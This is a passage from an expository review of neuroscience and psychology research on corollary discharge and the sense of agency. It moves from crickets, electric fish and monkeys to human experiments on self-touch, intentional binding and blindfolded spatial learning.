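A male cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together, and the sound is over 100 decibels where he makes it. His ears are on his front legs. If neurons in his auditory system respond less while he sings, the cause could be corollary discharge, the noise he has just made, or feedback from sense organs that detect the wings moving. Fukutomi and Carlson describe crayfish in which certain visual neurons stopped responding while the eye moved, even if an experimenter had moved it. Since there was no motor command when the experimenter moved the eye, sensory feedback must have been responsible.

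In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket* (2003), Poulet and Hedwig ruled out the alternative explanations one at a time. They removed one forewing so that the cricket made all the movements of singing but no sound, played artificial cricket song to it through a loudspeaker, and recorded from two types of neuron that carry sound information to the brain.

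| Neuron | Crickets | Firing rate between silent chirps | Firing rate during silent chirps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN1, which responds best to cricket song | 6 | 337 per second | 97 per second |
| AN2, which responds best to higher sounds | 9 | 353 per second | 108 per second |

They then cut the nerves, so that the isolated nervous system kept producing the rhythm of the song while nothing moved. The neurons still responded less during the chirps. This reduction could only have come from the part of the nervous system that generated the song.

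Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced this effect to a single identified neuron. Activating it made the auditory neurons less responsive, and silencing it during singing removed the damping. The neuron plays no part in producing the song. The University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing* describes it as running the length of the cricket's nervous system and connecting directly to neurons of the auditory pathway.

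The damping seems to protect the cricket's hearing. When Poulet and Hedwig played loud song to resting crickets, AN1 then fired 21% fewer impulses in response to a quieter sound. If a cricket's own song had this effect on him, he would hear rivals poorly between chirps.

This falls far short of telling self from world. The sounds in the table came from a loudspeaker, so they were exafference, but the neurons responded weakly to them because they arrived during a chirp. The signal turns the cricket's hearing down when his song would be loudest, rather than subtracting the song and leaving other sounds intact.

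Crickets have more than one corollary discharge. Hairs at the cricket's rear detect the rush of air from an approaching predator, but singing also stirs the air. Schöneich and Hedwig (2015) showed in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* that the neurons serving these hairs are also less active during song. A separate pathway must be responsible, because the damping occurs while the wings are opening, before the neuron that damps hearing becomes active, and driving that neuron has no effect on the neurons serving the hairs.

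### The fish that learns a negative image

African mormyrid fish produce brief electric pulses with an organ near the tail. They use their electrical senses to recognise other fish by their pulses, to detect nearby objects from distortions in their own pulses, and to find prey by the weak electric fields that all water animals produce. Fukutomi and Carlson explain that corollary discharge has a different effect on each of these senses. In the pathway for recognising other fish, it blocks the response to the fish's own pulse. In the pathway for detecting objects, it strengthens that response for a few thousandths of a second, because the fish's own pulse carries the information it needs.

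Detecting prey is the hardest case. The receptors that detect prey are so sensitive that each of the fish's own pulses disturbs them for about a tenth of a second. If the brain ignored these receptors for that long after every pulse, the fish would miss much of its prey.

Curtis Bell discovered how the fish solves this problem. He paralysed fish with curare, which also silenced the electric organ. The brain still sent out the command to produce a pulse, and Bell could record each command near the tail. Each time, his equipment delivered an electric pulse to the fish. At first, a neuron in the fish's electrical sensing area paused and then fired a burst after each pulse. After several minutes it hardly responded. When Bell stopped the pulses, the neuron responded to the command alone, with a pattern that was roughly the reverse of its original response.

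The numbers below are invented, and give the neuron's change in firing rate just after the command and then a little later.

| Stage | Caused by the pulse | Caused by the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few pulses | −20, then +30 | 0, then 0 | −20, then +30 |
| After several minutes | −20, then +30 | +20, then −30 | 0, then 0 |
| Pulses stop | 0, then 0 | +20, then −30 | +20, then −30 |

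If a worm swims by during the second stage and adds 5 to the neuron's firing rate, the total is 5, and the fish can detect the worm even while its own pulse is disturbing the receptors. This is the subtraction von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed. The reversed pattern, or "negative image", faded after the pulses stopped.

Here a nervous system learns which sensations follow from its own commands without being told which input is its own, like the creature in the earlier example that learned to predict when its view would slide. The fish had not produced the pulses in the usual way, but its commands triggered them through Bell's equipment, and the neuron learned to cancel them. For this neuron, reafference is any input that regularly follows the command.

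But some of this tuning does not depend on learning from the results of action. In some species, testosterone lengthens males' pulses in the breeding season, so the signal that blocks a fish's response to its own pulse must change its timing. In 2023 Carlson's laboratory reported that testosterone shifted the timing by a similar amount even in fish whose electric organs the researchers had surgically silenced. These fish could not have learned the new timing by sensing their own pulses.

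Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies* (2026) reports that Martin Jarzyna and Carlson have found where the shift arises. They gave fish testosterone and recorded electrical activity in six brain areas along the route from command to sensation. Activity became later and longer in a small cluster of cells called the mesencephalic command-associated nucleus, and areas further along the route showed the same change. The cluster also accounted for differences between two related species, one with short pulses and one with long pulses, and for changes with age in the species whose pulses can lengthen. So evolution, growth and hormones all seem to adjust the timing in the same place. The electric fish therefore give mixed evidence for the thesis that animals construct the distinction between self and world by acting, since one pathway learns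 the distinction from experience and a hormone adjusts it in another.

### Monkeys that turn their own heads

Kathleen Cullen and colleagues tested a situation much like the swivel chair by recording from neurons in monkeys' vestibular nuclei, where signals from the balance organs first reach the brain. The nerve fibres from the balance organs respond equally whether a monkey turns its own head or an experimenter turns it, but many neurons in the vestibular nuclei respond about 70% less when the monkey does the turning. In the chair example, such a neuron would respond to 30% of your own 60° per second and to all of the chair's 20° per second, for a total of 18 + 20 = 38° per second. The subtraction is incomplete at this stage, but the chair now accounts for more than half of the signal instead of a quarter.

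In studies published in 2001 and 2004, Jefferson Roy and Cullen then looked for the cause of the reduction. Stimulating the neck receptors by turning a monkey's body beneath its still head was not enough. A command alone was not enough either, since the neurons responded fully when a monkey strained to turn its head against a restraint while the experimenters rotated it. The reduction occurred only when the monkey commanded a head movement and the neck receptors confirmed that the movement had happened as expected. This fits the table of commands and limb movements in the discussion of Gapenne better than it fits Gapenne's own view that proprioception does the sorting.

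In another condition, the monkeys used a steering wheel to rotate the chair they sat in. They caused the movement and could predict it, but the neurons responded as they did when someone else turned the chair. So the neurons respond differently to turns of the head on the neck than to other turns, whether or not the monkey causes those other turns. The feeling of causing the movement, in the monkey or in a person driving a car, must come from somewhere else in the brain.

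Monkeys can update the prediction, as the electric fish can. In 2015 Jessica Brooks, Jerome Carriot and Cullen applied a load that made the head turn less than the monkey intended. Neurons in the cerebellum, a brain region that helps coordinate movement, at first responded as if someone else had moved the head. As the monkey got used to the load over many movements, the response shrank again.

### Why the room does not jump with the eyes

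Each time the eyes jump, the image of the room sweeps across the retina. On the corollary discharge account, the brain compensates for this shift by using its own command to the eye muscles. This would also explain why the room seems to move when you press gently on the side of your eye, since the image shifts without such a command. Evidence from patients who see the room move when they try and fail to turn a paralysed eye also supports the account.

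The brain could allow for the jump without subtracting motion. In 1992 Jean-René Duhamel, Carol Colby and Michael Goldberg found neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex that seem to adjust before the eyes move. Each neuron responds to things in one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. For example, a neuron might respond to lights 5° to the right of where the monkey is looking. Just before the eyes jump 10° to the right, it starts responding to lights 15° to the right, because they will be in its receptive field after the jump (15 − 10 = 5). Physiologists call this remapping. If the light is in the receptive field after the jump, it has stayed still.

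Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz looked for the signal that neurons receive about an upcoming eye jump. They traced a pathway from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger these jumps, through part of the thalamus to the frontal eye field, at the front of the brain. In a study published in 2002, they tested what this pathway does by temporarily silencing the relay in the thalamus with a drug. Monkeys saw two brief flashes and then had to look at the two places in turn, from memory.

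Suppose the first flash is 10° to the right and the second is 10° directly above the first. After looking at the first place, the monkey must look straight up. An animal that had lost track of its first jump would instead aim up and to the right, the direction of the second flash from its starting point, and miss by 10°. When the relay was silenced, the monkeys' second jumps erred in this direction by about a fifth of that amount. The error was only partial either because the brain has other ways to keep track of the eyes or because the drug left part of the pathway working. In 2006 Sommer and Wurtz reported that silencing the relay also reduced remapping in the frontal eye field by about half.

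These experiments tested aiming and the responses of neurons, which don't show what the monkey sees. For *Saccadic Corollary Discharge Underlies Stable Visual Perception* (2016), James Cavanaugh, Rebecca Berman, Wilsaan Joiner and Wurtz trained monkeys to report which way a target shifted while their eyes were jumping to it. The answers showed where the monkeys took their eyes to be pointing. If the eyes have moved 10° but the brain has registered only 9°, a target that stayed put will seem to have moved back by 1°. When the researchers silenced the relay, the monkeys' answers changed as expected if they misjudged where they were looking. The researchers ruled out signals from the eye muscles as the source of the judgements. Such signals exist, and *Oculomotor proprioception and corollary discharge*, the abstract of a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, treats them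 as an alternative strategy for moving accurately.

This is good evidence that corollary discharge affects perception, but weaker evidence that it keeps the whole scene stable, because the monkeys judged the position of a single target and did not report whether the room seemed to move.

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay thought the brain had no need to cancel the image motion caused by eye movements. When you run your hand across a table, the sensations in your fingertips change constantly, but the table doesn't seem to move, because a stationary table should feel like that to a moving hand. MacKay argued that a changing image is likewise the expected result when the eyes jump. In his view, the brain assumes that the world is stable unless there is strong evidence against it, and uses information about the movement only to check whether the change in the image is roughly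 right.

One point in MacKay's favour is that no signal in the brain is perfectly accurate. If the brain simply subtracted the eye jump it had ordered, every small error would make the room seem to twitch, several times a second. The strongest evidence for his view came from Bruce Bridgeman, Derek Hendry and Lawrence Stark, who moved the scene in front of people while their eyes were jumping. They reported in 1975 that people failed to notice shifts of up to about a third of the size of the jump. After a 12° jump, the scene could be 4° out of place without seeming to have moved, although people notice far smaller shifts when their eyes are still.

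That result seemed to show that the brain has only a rough idea of how far the eyes have moved. But in 1996 Heiner Deubel, Werner Schneider and Bridgeman found that people could detect much smaller shifts if the target was absent when their eyes landed and reappeared a fraction of a second later. The brain must therefore have had fairly accurate information about the eye movement, but did not use it to detect the shift when the target was already visible as the eyes landed.

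A calculation shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose the brain's prediction of where the target will appear has a typical error of 1° (a standard deviation), and that the target appears s degrees from the predicted place. Suppose also that the brain starts out with odds of 100 to 1 that the target stays put, and that if it does move, it is equally likely to end up anywhere within 10° on either side. The odds that it stayed put are then

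100 × 0.4 × e^(−s²/2) : 0.05.

When s is 2°, the odds are still about 108 to 1 that the target stayed put, but when s is 4°, they are nearly 4 to 1 that it moved. Movement becomes the more likely explanation at about 3.7°. If the target's absence makes the brain less confident that nothing has moved, so that the initial odds are even, this threshold falls to about 2°, though the prediction is no more accurate than before. In this model, the prediction comes from corollary discharge and the initial odds from MacKay's assumption. The participants in Atsma and colleagues' experiment behaved in much this way, treating small shifts as no shift at all.

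Remapping may also be less uniform than in the simple account. In 2014, Marc Zirnsak, Tirin Moore and colleagues mapped receptive fields in the frontal eye field in more detail and found that the fields mostly converged on the place where the eyes were about to land, and did not all shift by the size of the eye movement. One might expect this convergence if the monkey were attending to its target, and it would not by itself let neurons check whether the rest of the scene had stayed still.

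If the seen world looks stable largely because the brain assumes it is, that matters for the thesis that a stable world is constructed from the effects of one's movements, because the brain would be interpreting those effects by assuming a world that mostly stays still. It might have learned this assumption by moving around, but the assumption might also be innate, and experiments on adults' eye movements can't show which. Neither remapping nor the assumption of stability over a single eye movement applies to objects that have been out of view for an hour, so even a full explanation of why the room doesn't seem to jump would leave Hume's question about continued existence open.

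### Whether the signal is an origin of the self

Jékely and colleagues make the best-known argument that the self began with this kind of physiology. More precisely, they trace the body-self, in which an animal acts and senses as a single unit, to reafference. Some animals later evolved corollary discharge, and with it an "active neuronal marking of the distinction between self and other". Jékely and colleagues say these animals embody a self "in a richer sense".

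An example from Jékely and colleagues shows how much an animal can do without corollary discharge. The larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims by beating tiny hairs and has cells on its head that detect water flow. Some of these cells sit at the front, where the flow created by the larva's own swimming is zero, so they are likely to respond only to currents from outside. The larva's shape separates the two kinds of flow, with no need for a signal about its commands. Jékely and colleagues also suggest that contracting may feel different from being squeezed, in the sense that the two stimulate an animal's receptors differently.

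Even in animals that have it, corollary discharge may not distinguish what the animal causes from what the outside world causes. Crapse and Sommer, in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* (2008), call it a "remarkably uniform mechanism", but the cases share only a signal from the motor side that changes how the sensory side responds. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* pulls back from a vigorous touch to its mouth area, but not while it is feeding. Fukutomi and Carlson explain that neurons in its feeding circuit send a corollary discharge that suppresses the withdrawal. The slug therefore doesn't recoil from touches caused by its own feeding, but it also tolerates touches from outside. Like the cricket's, the signal gives one behaviour priority over another according to what the animal is doing, not according to whether the animal caused a particular touch or sound.

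Frith doubts that the worm, which suppresses its reflex to back away, represents stable surroundings at all. Pezzulo and colleagues reanalysed activity from 109 neurons in one such worm, held still in a tiny chamber. Although the worm was not moving and its surroundings were not changing, its neurons still went through patterns that corresponded to seven kinds of behaviour, such as crawling forward, reversing and turning. If we credit the worm with a self, that self might consist of something like this repertoire, which does not depend on the worm distinguishing itself from anything.

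The electric fish is a better candidate for a self, because its negative image separates its own contribution to its input from that of other sources, but it does so in only one sense and for one action. A self as ordinarily understood would have to be the same self across swimming, hearing and touch. The cricket's separate pathways for sound and wind show that a nervous system can have several corollary discharges with nothing tying them together. Jékely and colleagues propose that the body-self ties them together, but on their account it existed before corollary discharge evolved.

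*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* argues, in reply to Jékely and colleagues, that only their more advanced form of reafference can accompany sensation, and so consciousness. On this view, an animal that feels a touch needs at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and a neuron between them that can add the efference copy to the sensory signal. A cricket easily meets this requirement. But the cases in this section give no reason to think that feeling begins once an animal meets it. The cricket's signal makes its neurons respond less, the electric fish's makes some respond more, and either effect could occur in an animal that feels nothing.

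Physiologists have not yet found corollary discharge in jellyfish, comb jellies or the other animals that branched off before the ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates. Perhaps nobody has looked in the right place, and Jékely and colleagues suggest looking near the balance organs and eyes of swimming jellyfish. They also suggest that these animals may lack it because an animal that always does the same thing does not need a signal of its own actions. A jellyfish that always pulses could have senses permanently adjusted to pulsing. An animal needs to keep track of its actions once it has several to choose from, and if that is why the signal evolved, it is more closely connected with agency than with the boundary of the body.

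## Experiments on the sense of agency in people

The monkeys that steered their own chairs may have felt that they were causing the turns, but they couldn't report it. People can say whether they caused a movement, a touch or a sound, and experimenters can create situations in which their reports are sometimes wrong.

### Comparing and concluding

According to the comparator account, the sense of agency comes from the same predictions that help people control their movements. Veillette (2025), in *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness*, traces it to Irwin Feinberg in 1978 and Chris Frith in 1987, who wanted to explain symptoms of schizophrenia. It works like this:

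1. A forward model uses a copy of your motor command to predict what the movement will feel, look and sound like.
2. Your brain compares the prediction with what you actually sense.
3. If they match, it feels as if you did it. If they don't, it feels as if something else did.

If you push a door and it swings about as fast as you expected, you feel that you opened it. If it flies away from your hand, you look to see who pulled it.

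Veillette repeats Wen Wen and Patrick Haggard's version of the circularity objection, that people cannot learn what an action leads to without first working out which sensations it caused. Veillette answers that a creature could pick out the sensations whose timing matches that of its commands before it can predict what those sensations will be like.

In the rival account, people infer the feeling of agency from several cues, including the match between prediction and input, what they believed beforehand, how easily they chose the action, and how well things turned out. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes some of this inference as happening after the action.

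An example with invented numbers shows how the cues might combine. A person moves a hidden hand and watches a dot on a screen. They know that they control the dot on half of the trials, so the odds that they control it now start at 1 to 1. The dot's path looks like the path of their hand, which is three times as likely if they are in control. Then the dot lands on the target they were aiming for, which is twice as likely if they are in control. If these are separate pieces of evidence, the odds are now

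1 × 3 × 2 = 6 to 1.

A pure comparator account includes only the 3.

The outcome of people's actions seems to affect their sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a dot into a square with two keys. In some trials the computer ignored mistaken key presses, so the dot responded to fewer commands but reached the square more easily. People felt more in control in these trials. If the sense of agency came from a comparator that checks the result of each command, they should have felt less in control.

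Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, favour the view that people produce a movement by calling to mind the sensation they want, so the goal takes the place of a separate prediction. On this view, the sense of agency comes from a match between the goal and the result. This fits the findings from the assisted trials without extra cues, because the dot went where people wanted it to go.

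The cue account can explain more findings than the comparator account, but this is partly because it rules out less. Veillette complains that researchers tend to use the comparator where it works and add other cues where it fails. In the dot example, almost any rating would fit if we could change the 3 and the 2 afterwards.

Veillette's own experiment supports a role for signals from the body in the sense of agency. Electrical stimulation moved people's muscles shortly before they would have moved them on their own, and a program adjusted the timing until people said they had caused some of the movements but not others. The brain's early response to the stimulation helped predict which movements they would say they had caused. So people can feel that they caused a movement when a machine caused it, at least if they were about to make the same movement.

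### Touching oneself

People find it hard to tickle themselves, supposedly because they predict their own touch, which makes it feel weaker. In 1999 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert tested this with two robots. Participants moved one robot's arm with their left hand, and the other robot copied the movement and stroked their right palm. The experimenters then delayed the copy by up to 300 milliseconds or rotated its path by up to 90°. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) reports that longer delays and larger rotations made the stroke more ticklish. The participants caused every stroke, so causing a touch is not enough to weaken it, and the touch also has to arrive when and where the movement would lead one to expect it.

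People can learn a new expectation quickly. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* describes a similar setup in which participants compared an immediate stroke with one that came 150 milliseconds late. After exposure to the delay, they chose the late stroke as more ticklish less often than before. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2024), in *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch*, likewise found that exposure to delayed self-touch made ordinary self-touch feel stronger.

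Force gives a more exact measure. In 2003 Sukhwinder Shergill, Paul Bays, Frith and Wolpert asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger with the same force they had just felt. The force rose by about 38% on every turn. In their force-matching task, a motor pressed a lever onto a participant's left index finger, and the participant tried to reproduce the force. Participants pressed too hard when they pushed the lever with their right index finger, but came much closer when they controlled the motor with a joystick or slider.

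Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, reanalysed several datasets from this task and added 93 new participants. They compared the finger force with the slider force rather than with the original force, because errors in remembering the original should affect both in the same way. In their main group of 121 people, the finger force was on average 1.61 times the slider force, so self-touch lost 38% of its felt strength (1 − 1/1.61).

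The loss might be the same for every touch, or it might grow with the force. Suppose that people remember the original force correctly, that a fixed loss would be 1.2 newtons, and that a loss that grows with the force would also be 1.2 newtons when the force is 2 newtons.

| Force from the motor | Finger's force if the loss is fixed | Finger's force if the loss is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N | 2.2 N | 1.6 N |
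| 2 N | 3.2 N | 3.2 N |
| 3 N | 4.2 N | 4.8 N |

The data fit a proportional loss much better than a fixed one. A proportional loss also explains why people can feel even their lightest touch on their own skin, which a fixed loss would make imperceptible.

The result differs from the subtraction that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed. If the brain subtracted an accurate prediction, people would not feel their own touch. Valè and colleagues think that a proportional loss implies that the brain precisely predicts how strong the touch will be. But reducing the finger's sensitivity, as the cricket reduces the sensitivity of its hearing, would also weaken every touch by the same proportion.

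*Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006) gives better evidence for prediction. People tapped one finger with another, and the experimenters sometimes arranged for the fingers to miss each other. The passive finger still received a touch, and that touch still felt weaker than usual. Since the active finger had touched nothing, the weakening must have come from the expectation of contact.

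### Dampened or sharpened

Some psychologists think that prediction should strengthen expected sensations. Expected things are usually there, so a brain that favoured them would be right more often, especially when the input is faint or ambiguous. People report expected sights more readily than unexpected ones in experiments that involve no action. One study also found that a touch on one hand felt stronger when people triggered it by moving the other hand without making contact. Its findings led some to argue that self-touch feels weak only because both hands are touched at once, not because the brain predicts the touch.

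Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, tested whether acting makes a predicted touch feel stronger or weaker, in three experiments with 30 people each. A motor pressed the left index finger with 2 newtons and then with a varying force, and people said which felt stronger. In the first experiment, the 2-newton touch felt weaker when people triggered it by tapping a sensor just above the left finger than when they kept still. When they triggered it by moving the right finger towards the left without touching anything, it felt no different from when they kept still.

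The second experiment explained why moving had seemed to strengthen touch in the earlier study. That study had compared moving with a condition in which people got ready to move and then had to hold back. Job and Kilteni found that holding back itself makes a touch feel weaker, so touch during movement seemed stronger only by comparison.

In the third experiment, the finger hit the sensor on four trials out of five. On the rest, the sensor silently withdrew, and the motor pressed anyway when the finger reached the right place. The touch on these trials still felt weaker than it did to people who kept still, but the reduction was about 35% smaller than when the finger made contact. This confirms the result of Bays and colleagues.

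In the first two experiments, people's movements triggered a touch even without contact between parts of the body. This touch felt as strong as one from outside, though people could hardly have doubted that they were causing it. The neurons of the monkeys at the steering wheel behaved similarly. The weakening of touch therefore seems to depend on one part of the body touching another, and it is a poor measure of whether people feel that they caused something.

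In *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) looked for the brain's prediction of touch in 24 people. The participants pressed a lever either directly above their left index finger or 25 centimetres to the side, and received the same puff of pressure on that finger. When the lever was above the finger, the brain responded less to the touch. The cerebellum also had a stronger influence on the part of the cortex that processes touch in the half-second before the puff, which is where and when a forward model should be at work.

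The evidence on sight is much less favourable to dampening. In *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex*, van Kemenade and Muckli (2026) scanned 26 people while a sound indicated which way a pattern of stripes would tilt. Eight seconds later the stripes appeared, either when the person pressed a button or automatically. Dampening should make the brain's response to self-triggered stripes weaker and harder to read. Sharpening should make it weaker overall but easier to read, because the cells still active would be the relevant ones.

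Neither happened. The response to self-triggered stripes was stronger. A program could read the tilt from the response 71% of the time when people triggered the stripes and 75% of the time when the stripes came by themselves, a difference that was not statistically significant (chance was 50%). The program could also read the tilt slightly better than chance before the stripes appeared, whether or not the person was going to trigger them. The response to self-triggered stripes may have been stronger because people paid closer attention when they had to press a button.

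Dampening and sharpening may occur in different situations. The evidence for dampening is strong when people touch themselves, whereas most of the support for sharpening comes from studies in which people saw what they expected but did not act. Van Kemenade and Muckli found most support for a theory that combines the two, in which the brain first prepares for what it expects and then boosts informative surprises.

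### Closer together in time

Researchers often want a measure of agency that does not require asking people about it. In 2002 Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key, which produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and report where a clock hand had been when they pressed or when they heard the tone. Compared with judgements of each event on its own, people judged the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier. The interval had in effect shrunk from 250 to

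250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds.

When a magnetic pulse to the brain made a person's finger twitch, the perceived interval between the twitch and the tone that followed grew to 308 milliseconds. When people moved the finger voluntarily, the interval seemed shorter than it was. Haggard and colleagues called this shortening "intentional binding", and it became a standard measure of agency.

The best recent evidence for this use comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), which pools 75 studies. People's judgments of when the action happened shifted modestly, and their judgments of when the outcome happened shifted a lot. Both shifts were larger when the action was more voluntary. *The Power of Suggestion* reports that binding shrank when hypnotic suggestion made people experience their own actions as involuntary. *It's Not My Fault* reports that it also shrank when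 people's actions lost them money, as expected if they use the outcome to judge whether they were responsible.

The rival explanation is that people judge two events as closer in time if they think one caused the other, because they assume causes and effects occur close together. On this view, a deliberate key press produces binding only because it is an obvious cause. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports that mechanical causes produce binding too. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) reports that binding in virtual reality was the same size with and without intentional action when the two conditions matched in what people saw and when they saw it.

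This view can also explain the effect of the magnetic pulse. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that causal inference predicts that the twitch and the tone will seem further apart in time, presumably because people do not think the twitch causes the tone. Both sides can therefore accept that involuntary movements reduce binding. To decide between them, researchers need to compare voluntary and involuntary movements that people can predict equally well.

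Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence in favour of the existence of 'intentional' binding*, made this comparison with voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events, and found no extra binding for the voluntary ones. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, repeated the virtual-reality test. They suspected that people's estimates had drifted towards the average interval and hidden a difference. When they presented each interval in a separate block, active movements did produce more binding than passive ones. The pooled analysis cannot settle the matter, because many of the older studies did not match the conditions in this way.

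There are also doubts about the measure's reliability. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed a shift in the unexpected direction for the action or the outcome. In *Method matters* (2026), Silver, Tatler and colleagues asked some people to type their estimate of an interval and others to reproduce it by pressing a key twice. The two methods often gave opposite patterns. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, also from 2026, found that the perceived interval shrank more for passive movements than for active ones at the two longer delays it tested.

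Binding still has some connection to the feeling of agency. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), people acted jointly with another person or with a computer. Binding was much the same with either partner, which suggests that it mostly reflects how predictable the outcome is. But among the human pairs, people who felt more in control showed more binding, and they tended to be the ones leading the movement. It seems safest to treat binding as a sign that people take two events to be cause and effect. Feeling that one acted is a common reason for seeing them that way, but not the only one.

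### Whose hand, and which dot

Other researchers ask people directly whether what they see is their own. In a 1997 experiment by Elena Daprati and colleagues, people moved a hidden, gloved hand and watched a screen showing either that hand or an experimenter's in the same kind of glove. They rarely mistook the experimenter's hand for their own when it moved differently, but did so on about 30% of trials when it made the same movement.

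People are also poor at noticing their own corrections. Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod reported in 1998 that people drawing a line to a target with their hand hidden could compensate when a computer bent the line on the screen by up to 10°. But they said that their hand had gone more or less where the line went. Some part of the brain had registered the mismatch and corrected for it, yet they did not feel that anything had interfered. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that a mismatch makes people feel that something else is responsible, unless only large mismatches do.

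People seem to err towards claiming control. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants rotated a hidden hand and judged whether a dot was following it. The dot followed the hand on half of the trials, but in a pilot experiment participants showed a strong bias towards saying that it did.

In ordinary life, people usually have to work out which of many things they control. Wen and Haggard studied this in 2018 by having people search for one object among several moving ones. Each object's path mixed the person's own movement with movement from another source, so a person might have 50% control over an object, for example. When people had half control over all the other objects, an object they controlled more caught their attention, but one they controlled less did not. When they fully controlled the others, an object they controlled slightly less stood out. This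 makes sense if people first look for something they can control and then watch for signs that they are losing control of it. *Perception and control* adds that sensitivity to gaining control and sensitivity to losing it are related in different ways to how well people learn a new movement.

### Whose error

If a movement goes wrong, either the person's body or something outside it may be responsible. Max Berniker and Konrad Körding proposed in 2008 that the nervous system estimates which is responsible and uses that estimate to decide when to apply the correction it learns. Someone whose right arm is tired should push harder with that arm whatever they are holding, but not with the left. Someone using a heavy hammer should push harder with either arm, but only when holding that hammer. Berniker and Körding showed that a model working this way could reproduce patterns of transfer that others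 had reported, but they did not run a new experiment.

JoAnn Kluzik and colleagues published a direct test in the same year. People reached for targets while holding the handle of a robot that pushed their arm off course, and they learned to push back. The experimenters then detached the handle while the participants watched. The participants still showed about 40% of the correction that they showed when the robot's force vanished without warning, so they had not attributed the error entirely to the robot. When the force had built up gradually during training, they kept about 60%.

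A gradual change is more like what happens to one's own muscles, so it is reasonable to attribute more of it to oneself. The participants in Kim and colleagues' cursor experiment seem to have made the same kind of judgement. People can make it without feeling anything about the error.

### Does control change the world?

If the notions of self and world depend on each other, a change in one should show up in the other. Most of the experiments above were not designed to detect this. Participants judged how strong a touch felt, when a tone occurred or how much control they had, not whether anything seemed less external, less stable or less real.

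The studies of movement errors come closest to measuring both the sense of agency and the sense of an independent world, because the more of an error people blame on themselves, the less they blame on the robot. But these studies are about who or what caused a particular change, and people take the robot to exist independently whether they blame it or their own arm.

Control does not seem to determine what people take to be external, since a cursor that someone controls perfectly still looks like a thing on a screen. Liesner and Kunde point out that if controlling an input made it part of the self, everything you see would be part of you, because you control what you see by moving your eyes. They also report that people feel less agency over a tool or cursor when its movement conflicts in space with the felt movement of the hand, even if they can control it equally well. In their view, something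 becomes part of the bodily self only if it is linked to private sensations such as touch and proprioception.

The evidence linking prediction to the perceived stability of the world is stronger. In 2001 Thomas Haarmeier, Peter Thier and colleagues had people follow a moving target with their eyes while the background moved in a fixed relation to the eye movement. Exposure to this changed people's judgements of whether a background was standing still. So whether the surroundings look stable depends partly on what people have learned to expect from their own movements. But there is no reason to think that these people felt any less in control of their eyes, so the result does not support a link between stability and the feeling of agency.

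Suggestive evidence on the sense of reality points in the other direction. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) describes people who stared into a mirror until they felt dissociated, meaning detached from themselves or their surroundings. Their sense of agency fell, both in what they reported and in how they judged the timing of a key press and a tone. We would expect this if the two notions were connected, but staring into a mirror might also disturb attention, which could affect both.

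Siegel's imaginary doll suggests a cleaner experiment. In virtual reality, researchers could show people a doll that gradually stops responding to changes in their viewpoint, and ask them how real it looks and how much control they feel. They could then move the same people past the doll in a wheelchair, with the same changes in view. If the doll seems to lose its reality just as fast for passengers, then how real it looks depends on the match between viewpoint and view, not on who controls the movement.

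## How people learn a space through touch and through substitute senses

For *The dynamic process of cognitive mapping in the absence of visual cues*, Yaski, Portugali and Eilam put ten adults in a position similar to that of Mukhopadhyay's imaginary blind man by having them walk blindfolded around an unfamiliar room for ten minutes. Haken and Portugali (2021), in *Information and Self-Organization II*, report that the participants all went through much the same patterns of movement. They first walked in loops, then followed the walls, counted their steps, cut across the middle and finally moved about freely.

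Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire. All ten correctly described the room as rectangular, but only four estimated its size correctly. Eight said their main method was following the walls, and all ten said the layout had become clear only by the end.

Shape may be easier to learn than size because a mistake about the length of one's steps affects only the size. Suppose a person walks along a 6-metre wall in ten steps of 60 centimetres. If they think their steps are 70 centimetres long, they will take the wall to be 7 metres long. They will overestimate the other walls by the same proportion, so their model of the room will have the right shape but a floor area 36% too large. This error does no harm inside the room, because a model measured in steps predicts what they will touch as well as one measured in metres.

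The imaginary man began from a fixed spot inside his front door, and rodents do something similar. Blumenfeld Lieberthal and Eilam (2025) explain in *There Is No Place Like Home* that a rodent in an unfamiliar place soon adopts a "home base", where it crouches and grooms, stays for long periods and keeps returning. It travels out slowly along winding paths, with many stops, but runs back quickly and directly. To do that, it has to keep track of where the base is while it is away.

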